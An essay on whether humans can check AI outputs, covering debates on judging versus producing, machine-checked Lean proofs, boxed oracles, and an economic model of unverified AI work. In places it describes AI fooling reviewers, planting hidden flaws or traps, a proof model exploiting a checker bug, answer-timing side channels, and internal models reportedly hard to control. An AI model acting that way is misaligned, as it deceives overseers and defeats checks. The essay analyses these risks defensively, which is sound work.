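Defenders of Christiano's view reply that he claims only that judging is easier than producing, whereas Wentworth argues against the claim that judging is easy. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against Christiano's claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw, and for almost everyone it wouldn't be.

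That reply is correct, but making it concedes a lot. The waste company from the earlier example, facing a loss 1,000 times the benefit, needed a check that caught more than 99.1% of bad designs. Suppose a reviewer spends one hour for every hundred hours of design work and catches 80% of the bad ones. Judging then takes far less time than producing, but it still falls far short of what the company needs. The company could pay for another fifty hours of review, but this helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Wentworth adds that a single property people can't verify is enough to rule out delegating to an AI if their survival depends on that property.

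Cryptography shows how both of them can be right. The designers of AES, a standard method of encryption, relied on decades of research into how attackers break ciphers. Learning what to check for probably took the field much more work than designing AES itself, and nobody has proved that AES is secure. Christiano maintains that it is still easier to recognise a good cipher or a good attack than to invent one. This seems right once an attack is public, since any competent cryptographer can then test a new cipher against it. Before that, a cipher's designers usually know no more about the attack than its judges do. But an AI that had discovered an attack by itself could design a cipher that passed every known test and was still vulnerable to that attack.

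### Kempe's proof

In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set one aside, assumed that the rest of the map already had a valid colouring, and tried to free a colour for the missing country. Suppose this country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and green countries connected to the red neighbour. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it frees red for the missing country. If it does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts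 from the blue neighbour frees blue.

In his attempted proof of the four-colour theorem, Kempe sometimes needed to make two colour swaps at once when a country had five neighbours. Either swap would work alone, but the first can break the barrier that the second relies on. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries where this happens.

Wentworth can point out that the proof was short, its author was honest, and trained readers had every chance to find the error. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step, but readers in the 1880s had only their own judgement. The proof wasn't checked continuously during the eleven years it was accepted, and many of the people who accepted it had probably never tried the five-neighbour case on an awkward map. But somebody who needed the proof in 1885 would have mistakenly taken six years without an objection as good evidence that it was correct.

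The evidence for the relative claim is much stronger. Once Heawood had drawn his map, anyone with four coloured pencils could confirm that Kempe's method failed on it. A correct proof took until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Judging Kempe's attempt was much easier than producing a correct proof, but it was still too slow for anyone who had to rely on the answer in the meantime. The delay harmed nobody, because the theorem turned out to be true and no lives depended on it.

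### Leike's plan to automate alignment research

Leike wants AI systems to do most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it. In March 2022 he asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000.

Wentworth objected that selecting ideas because they look promising also selects ideas that fool the reviewer. He expects only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that a reviewer would approve to be correct, because correctness is an additional and very demanding condition. Christiano replied that the same reasoning applies to proposals by humans, and that a more informative question is whether fooling people is easier than doing good work. He thinks fooling people is obviously easier when the evaluation is short, but that good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass when the evaluation is long and equally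 well-informed critics are looking for holes. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe how they reached an idea, whereas an AI could reach it in one way and present a different, human-looking argument for it.

Leike's main evidence from research is an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The two committees still agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and he reports 94% agreement on accepting the top-rated papers.

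The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each picked a quarter of submissions at random, roughly the NeurIPS acceptance rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. With 77% agreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews carry information, as Leike says, and they take little effort. But agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because both committees can miss the same flaw.

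Another of his arguments, which doesn't depend on NeurIPS, is that if people can't judge alignment research, a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so human research would be in trouble too. That may well be so, but people could also be too easily convinced, in which case they would accept both correct and incorrect solutions.

The 2022 essay lists some exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that some scrambled data contains one. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledged such cases but maintained that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way around, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can easily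 make one.

Two of the exceptions in Leike's essay bear more directly on the dispute with Yudkowsky. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. And if a program might be dangerous to run, reviewers have to judge it by reading alone. Leike thinks rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. If he is right, judging would be harder than producing for the outputs that worry Yudkowsky.

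By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic and was more optimistic than he had ever been. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that simple changes to training had made recent models much better behaved, and that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. Researchers could still read and understand what models produced, and many of their methods depended on this. Leike's clearest concession is that a lot of current approaches "won't work the same way" once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks. He compares that situation to improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

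Leike's plan is meant to avoid the need for that kind of judgement. People would only have to build an AI about as good as they are at alignment research and trust it to solve the harder problem. They could follow its work because alignment research is their own field. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI at that level to be too weak to solve alignment, but Leike argues that if humans could eventually solve it, an automated researcher of human ability could too.

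Some of the difficulty has already appeared in work that people can still follow. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success and made little progress, and he says they don't really know why. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems as barely trying on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing. If that is right, people may get poor research from these systems well before they get research too advanced to follow.

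Leike suggests working around weak judgement by letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having models replicate the most interesting results many times. A commenter on the essay objected that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, tend to make the same ones. The commenter added that every part of research involves small judgement calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, so people can't check them separately. Replication by the same model would catch chance results but could repeat a shared error every time.

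## The case for accepting only outputs a machine can check

If copies of one model repeat each other's mistakes, it makes sense to look for a checker that isn't a model. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on such a checker. People would let a powerful, untrusted AI search by any method, but would use an output only if it came with a *certificate*, meaning extra material that makes some property of the output easy to verify. For example, the numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying them, without having to trust whoever or whatever found them.

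A hostile AI could withhold a certificate, but it couldn't produce a valid one for a false claim. People could therefore rely on the certified property without knowing the AI's goals.

### How a proof assistant works

In mathematics, certificates of this kind already exist for very hard claims. A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a formal proof by fixed rules. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

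A formal proof includes every step, even those an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, so a program can check each one against fixed rules. One rule is that "A" and "if A then B" together give B. To apply it, the program compares the A in one line with the A in the other and rejects the step if they don't match. The check doesn't depend on what A means. Kempe's argument about map colouring would have failed at the step that makes two colour swaps, because he would have needed a formal proof that the second swap still works after the first, and sometimes it doesn't.

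In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* makes the final check on a proof. The rest of the software, and whoever wrote the proof, can be wrong or malicious without affecting the result, as long as the kernel is correct and runs separately. A proof with a billion steps takes longer to check than one with ten, but the kernel does the same thing at each step.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because the kernel can't check whether they express what anyone meant. Lean's users share much of that work through Mathlib, a library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. If a new theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions, people may have just a few new lines to read.

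Until recently, writing formal proofs was too slow for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026) that this proof follows a 1995 account of the original human argument. People could therefore have worked it out themselves, so the Riemann hypothesis is a much better test.

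### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, every point where it equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane. Mathematicians failed to prove this for 167 years.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code is about 17 million lines long, so reading it nonstop at ten seconds a line would take more than five years.

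The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced a formal statement, so people had settled the wording before there was a proof. In English, it says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
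- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it, and all of them got the same exported proof file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. This file is inert data, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with the check.

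Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and published the scripts so anyone can repeat them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted it after five hours.

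People therefore had to judge a short statement, the definitions behind it and the reliability of the checkers. They did not have to understand the argument, so mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before most of them could explain why. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright.

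This is a clear counterexample to the claim that people can't check novel outputs. It also answers Yudkowsky's objection that a superintelligence could argue convincingly for false conclusions, because how convincing an argument is doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it.

### Whether an unread proof means trusting the AI

People don't have to take an AI's word for a proof that is too long for anyone to read if a computer can check it. Similarly, if somebody offers two 500-digit factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them by computer without trusting whoever found them.

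The objection is more serious when AI also writes the checkers. Claude wrote con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, describes it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, and Lean's original kernel has checked that proof. A flaw planted in con-leche would have to get past the original kernel, and a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have to get past the other checkers. A false proof could still get through, but relying on these checks is very different from taking Claude's word.

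People have to trust the AI again if they rely on something the machine didn't check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids, can break down. It published a paper along with Lean code, which a computer can check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the code proves the theorem but show that it doesn't follow the paper's argument. For example, one estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the code needs five. They conclude that Lean hasn't shown the paper to be right, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

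They also give a simpler example, in which a user asked a chatbot to translate into Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the argument uses the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors. Anyone who took this proof as confirmation of the original argument would be mistaken and could reuse the wrong factorisation elsewhere.

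### Errors in the checker

The kernel can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated type of definition. Somebody could put nonsense there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

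The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after somebody sent them a minimal example.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he didn't know of a single case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is a reasonable answer, although those bugs were found by deliberately searching for them. A second checker helps a lot if its bugs differ from the kernel's, but an adversary can look for a proof that exploits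 bugs in both.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody told it to. However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes something close to this. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on a bug that made Lean report success although the kernel had never checked a complete proof. Training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards those accepted by mistake. This bug was outside the kernel, so rechecking the finished proofs separately would have exposed it.

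Con-leche's formal proof rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm, but not bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and verified the translation. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

The remaining assumption is that the underlying mathematics is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with an added axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. If that assumption failed, the problem would extend far beyond dishonest AI. Errors in the checker seem easier to manage than errors in theorem statements, because one repair to the checker protects every later proof, while each new theorem needs its own correct statement.

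### Statements that do not say what people meant

Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake does little harm, because the statement is false and nobody can prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. An AI can prove it, and people may then believe that a much harder problem has been solved.

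In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, took a few hours to find and formalise a solution to problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Thomas Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. The formal statement matched Erdős's words, but nobody had noticed that those words described an easier version of the problem until the AI solved it.

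Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi and Bhat's team ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, in 13 versions of five collections that developers use to test AI provers. The checks flagged 4,833 possible defects, and a machine could confirm that the statement was defective in 398 cases. Many of the versions overlap, so these figures aren't error rates. Some defects come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2 divided by 0 is 0.

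In another case, somebody tried to say that N was the smallest number of steps after which a sequence repeats, by assuming that it doesn't repeat after any smaller number. But every sequence "repeats" after zero steps, so the assumption could never be true, and an AI could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

AI review doesn't reliably catch these errors. *AI4SLT* (2026), a paper on an AI-assisted project in machine learning theory, reports three false statements that the AI missed in several rounds of review and a person found by constructing counterexamples. The AI had repeatedly failed to complete the proofs, and the paper recommends treating such failures as a reason to recheck the statement. This wouldn't flag a statement that is too easy, because the AI could complete the proof.

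The amount people have to read also varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis needed only definitions already in Mathlib. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. He says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. His argument is fair for honest mistakes, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but it doesn't rule out an adversary choosing wrong definitions under which the theorem holds.

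Readers also have to check that the code states the right theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it does, though OpenAI never said so.

### Programs and the physical world

Many useful outputs are programs, and a proof assistant can check claims about programs. The user writes a specification, and the AI returns a program with a proof that it meets the specification for every possible input. For a sorting program, the specification must say that the output is in increasing order and contains the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

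*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested how well AI can write verified programs from 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% of those in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% of those in Lean. On a narrower test that asked models to verify Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

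This had gone much further by October 2026 with con-leche, a proof checker that checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. De Moura reports that it needs only 69% as many instructions as the official kernel, so the guarantee didn't slow it down. But an expert supervised the work closely, and a proof checker is unusually easy to specify, since the main requirement is that it never accepts a false proof. A good tutor or a fair hiring program would be much harder to specify.

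Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the approach to physical systems, starting with computer chips that refuse to run any program without a suitable proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which they co-wrote, names the three parts such a system needs:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
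- **A verifier** produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

For the waste company's plastic-eating microbe, the world model would have to describe how the bacterium grows, mutates and exchanges genes in a landfill. The specification might require the chance of antibiotic resistance spreading beyond the site to stay below one in a million. The verifier would then calculate or prove a bound on that chance.

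Machine-checked mathematics is good evidence that the verifier is feasible, but much weaker evidence that the other two parts are. A mathematician doesn't need a world model, and a programmer needs only a model of how the computer runs the code. Even then, the bugs that con-leche's proof can't exclude come from differences between that model and the real machine. A landfill is far harder to model. If the model left out an enzyme's ability to destroy penicillin, the verifier could issue a valid certificate for a microbe that spreads antibiotic resistance.

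In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world. He argued that for the most serious threats, such as engineered pathogens, nobody has models detailed enough to support a strong guarantee. He added that a proof about a physical device also depends on people continuing to inspect the device, because somebody might alter it. Critics also doubt that a specification can list every harm it should exclude.

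Dalrymple and his co-authors don't require a perfect model. A model can leave some quantities uncertain, and the verifier can then check that a design is safe across the whole range. If nobody knows whether one bacterium in a thousand or one in a million will pass on a gene, the proof has to cover both. This makes the certificate more trustworthy, but fewer designs will qualify. For the microbe, the range might be so wide that no design qualifies, while an enzyme in a steel tank might pass easily. The approach still can't account for a process missing from the model.

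As of 2026, the method is strong for mathematics and for software with a clear specification. Its large successes are in those fields, and they don't show that anyone can write an adequate model of an ecosystem.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Years before the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about whether such a system could be both safe and useful. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, which she thinks would be safer than one that acts in the world. Bob objects that its answers could still manipulate people. Alice proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, then also limiting it to a few bits per answer, sent at fixed times. Bob replies that even a choice between two policies could steer the future toward a hostile AI.

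Alice finally proposes that the AI should only prove theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier would read each proof, output 1 or 0, and then be destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless".

Alice suggests asking the AI about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says most of MIRI's research is thinking up theorems, not proving them, so a boxed AI that only proved theorems would have put MIRI's field ahead by perhaps a week or a month. An AI that also suggested which theorems to prove would be much more useful, but it could lead researchers toward an AI design with a hidden trap.

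An AI has since proved Alice's example, and Bob is right that the proof doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. But he calls the box useless only because he measures usefulness by pivotal acts. By almost any other standard, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is extremely valuable.

People also handled the actual proof much less cautiously than Alice would have. They downloaded the code, ran it, and are now studying it for new ideas, so they are exposed to far more than a single bit of the AI's output. A file can be unsafe to open even if it contains a certificate that a theorem is true. Buzzard ran Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

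Simon Fischer replied to Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2022 with a more ambitious version of the box that would use *interactive proofs*, in which a weak but careful verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose somebody claims that two brands of cola taste different, but you can't taste the difference. You secretly pour one of them, chosen at random, ask which it is, and repeat this 20 times. If the brands were indistinguishable, the taster would have about a one in a million chance of getting every answer right, so 20 correct answers would make you nearly certain of a difference you can't taste.

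Computer scientists have proved that this method works for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The prover can therefore also establish a "no" answer, such as "no shorter design meets this specification", which may have no short written proof.

Fischer uses this to build a whole design from yes-or-no answers. Suppose engineers have a complete formal specification for a circuit. They ask the AI whether any design of at most 1,000 bits meets it, then try other lengths until they find the shortest that works. Next they ask whether a working design of that length starts with 0, and continue one bit at a time. After roughly a thousand questions they have the alphabetically first of the shortest designs. Only one design fits that description, and the AI has to prove every answer, so a hostile AI can't choose a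 design that contains a trap, though the design might still be harmful by accident.

The AI could still refuse to answer some questions, which might lead people to ask others and build something it prefers. Fischer considers this a potentially fatal problem, and suggests replacing an AI that seems to be withholding answers, or committing to a list of questions in advance. The AI could also send a message through how long it takes to answer, so the verifier should release every answer at a fixed time.

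Fischer thinks the box could clearly produce verified software and find security flaws, but neither would be enough for a pivotal act. Designing molecular machines would be enough if someone could specify them mathematically, but Fischer doesn't know whether anyone can. Bob's complaint about theorems applies here too. Researchers who could state exactly what a safe molecular machine must do and must never do would already have finished much of the work they wanted the AI for.

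## The case that the danger comes from choosing to rely on unchecked work

Most useful outputs come without a certificate, so someone has to decide whether to use them. If the waste company leaves its microbe in the freezer, the plastic stays in the landfill but no resistance gene spreads, so slow checking holds back both the benefit and the harm. If the company releases the microbe unchecked, the danger comes from that decision as well as from the genome.

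Catalini and colleagues built an economic model around this idea. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource, and that firms will often use it without checking.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have AI do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what the firm pays for an expert to establish whether the result is good:

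cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

The delay before the outcome is known is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. A long delay raises the cost of checking even if the review takes only an hour, because whoever signs off is responsible until the outcome is clear. Experience lowers the cost because a veteran can often tell where a plan is heading without waiting. But if veterans' wages rise faster than their experience, hiring a better expert makes the check more expensive.

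A firm automates a task if AI costs less than the person it would replace. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. These two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with examples.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: fixing a bug that a test reproduces | Runaway risk zone: planning investments for a pension fund |
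| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: negotiating a peace treaty |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top row, but in this model it doesn't move them from right to left. Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. This gap can understate the share of tasks in the runaway risk zone. If AI can do 70% of tasks and people can check 50%, the gap is 20 points. But some of the tasks people can check may be ones AI can't do, like the leaking pipe. If AI can do and people can check only 40% of tasks, the other 30% that AI can do are in the runaway risk zone.

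The model also predicts that checking will get more expensive, because people learn to judge work by doing it. If AI takes over half of the work that trains new experts and no other training replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves, and at the same wage every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with AI taking over work that trains new experts, but it will take years to find out whether firms end up with worse reviewers.

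### Why a firm skips the check

Suppose a firm uses AI to prepare tax returns and saves $100 on each compared with paying an accountant. Two per cent of the returns contain a serious mistake that an accountant would have avoided. An audit finds each mistake three years later, at a cost of $10,000, so the expected loss is $200 per return. An accountant could catch every mistake by reviewing the finished returns for $60 each.

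If the firm had to pay for all the losses, it would buy the review. Now suppose it pays for only 10% of them and its clients bear the rest.

| Choice | Firm's gain per return | Clients' gain per return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Use AI and check | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Use AI without checking | $80 | −$180 | −$100 |

The firm makes twice as much by skipping the check. Over 1,000 returns, it makes $80,000 while its clients lose $180,000. It would start checking only if it had to bear more than 30% of the losses, because a review costs $60, which is 30% of $200.

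If a review cost $150, checking would never pay, and society as a whole would do best if the firm went back to accountants. But the firm would switch back only if it bore more than half of the losses. Otherwise it would keep using AI without checking, as in the model's runaway risk zone.

Catalini and colleagues call the damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of AI work by the unverified share and by how far the work departs from what people wanted. In this example, that is 1,000 returns × 1 × 0.02, or 20 bad returns. They chose the name because bad work looks just like good work at first, so the clients here will be satisfied for three years.

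The model counts only verified AI work as production, which goes too far. By that measure, the 980 correct returns would contribute nothing, even though those clients got what they paid for. If each mistake cost only $1,000, the expected loss would be $20 per return, and spending $60 to prevent it would be wasteful. Leaving a large share of work unverified is therefore not dangerous in itself.

### Whether human checking can keep up

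Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because AI labour grows with computing power while checking depends on human time. This is partly true by definition. Once a machine can run a check, such as a software test, they count it as execution rather than verification in their model. Human verification therefore covers only the checks that nobody has automated yet, so its failure to scale is weak evidence about how many outputs people can check.

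The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example, because software did nearly all of the checking, which would count as execution in the model. Each hour of the mathematicians' attention therefore covered far more mathematics than before. Safety depends on how much human time each output needs, and this can fall a long way.

The gap also widens in the simplified model because computing power lowers the cost to automate but not the cost to verify. If better tools halved both costs every year, tasks would become affordable to check as well as to automate. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools, along with simulated practice for future reviewers. They are much more wary of having AI check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots.

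Their assumption is most convincing when checking a result means waiting to see its effects. They mention thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. It turned out to cause severe birth defects, and faster computers would not have shortened the wait for affected babies to be born.

### Institutions that set the pace

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to move faster than the checks on AI's work, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organisations to slow AI's effects. They think AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than progress in AI will.

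Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. People who want to protect existing institutions often stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster, such as by running some tests on computers. Trials delay good drugs as well as bad ones, so a faster, equally reliable test would save lives.

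Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If AI improves mainly at work that people can check, valuable outputs that nobody can check may arrive more slowly than Yudkowsky fears. However, these results show only that reviewers can recognise research worse than their own, not whether they could judge research better than their own.

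Institutions also sometimes adopt poorly checked tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety testing slows AI's spread in high-stakes fields. But they also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals relied on although it missed two thirds of cases. People could understand its predictions, and hospitals could have compared them with what happened to patients, so the harm clearly came from relying on the tool too early.

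Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand failures, the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the waste company's case, resilience reduces the loss if the microbe turns out to be bad, so the company needs less certainty before using it, even if nobody gets better at checking.

### Where checking already holds things up

Researchers post papers on arXiv before journals review them, and volunteer moderators screen what comes in. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in the latest month, and those papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month while it works out better procedures.

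Avasthi (2026) objects that the number of papers arXiv takes each month now depends on moderators' limited time rather than on how much research people are doing. A careful author with three good papers has to wait just as a careless one does. Moderators don't try to establish whether a paper's results are correct, yet even this light check has become a bottleneck.

SocArXiv, a similar service for the social sciences, went further. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators. Both services chose to accept fewer papers rather than stop screening them. This is easier for them than for a company, because they don't earn money from each paper they accept.

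AI companies have a similar bottleneck in their own software. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that by September AI was making 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind. But only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people still had to set the direction, make corrections or rewrite important parts.

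That figure overstates how much of the work is checking, since deciding what a program should do is different from judging whether it does it. Human involvement also hasn't prevented large gains. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

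At another laboratory, engineers now ship so much code that it is hard for people to keep reading it all closely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Reading all of it as closely as before would take each engineer eight times as long. Unless reading code used to take very little of their time, they must now leave much of the reading to machines or read less carefully.

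### Models that companies hold back

By November 2026 the doubts extended to whole models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

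This is partly what the reliance view predicts. The companies have very capable models that they can't show to be safe, so the public gets neither the full benefit nor the full risk. But the companies still use the models themselves, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

How much a company can safely use such a model depends on the task. An unreleased research version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Lean could check it. If the same model writes code for training its successor, the company has no comparably strong check on what that code will do.

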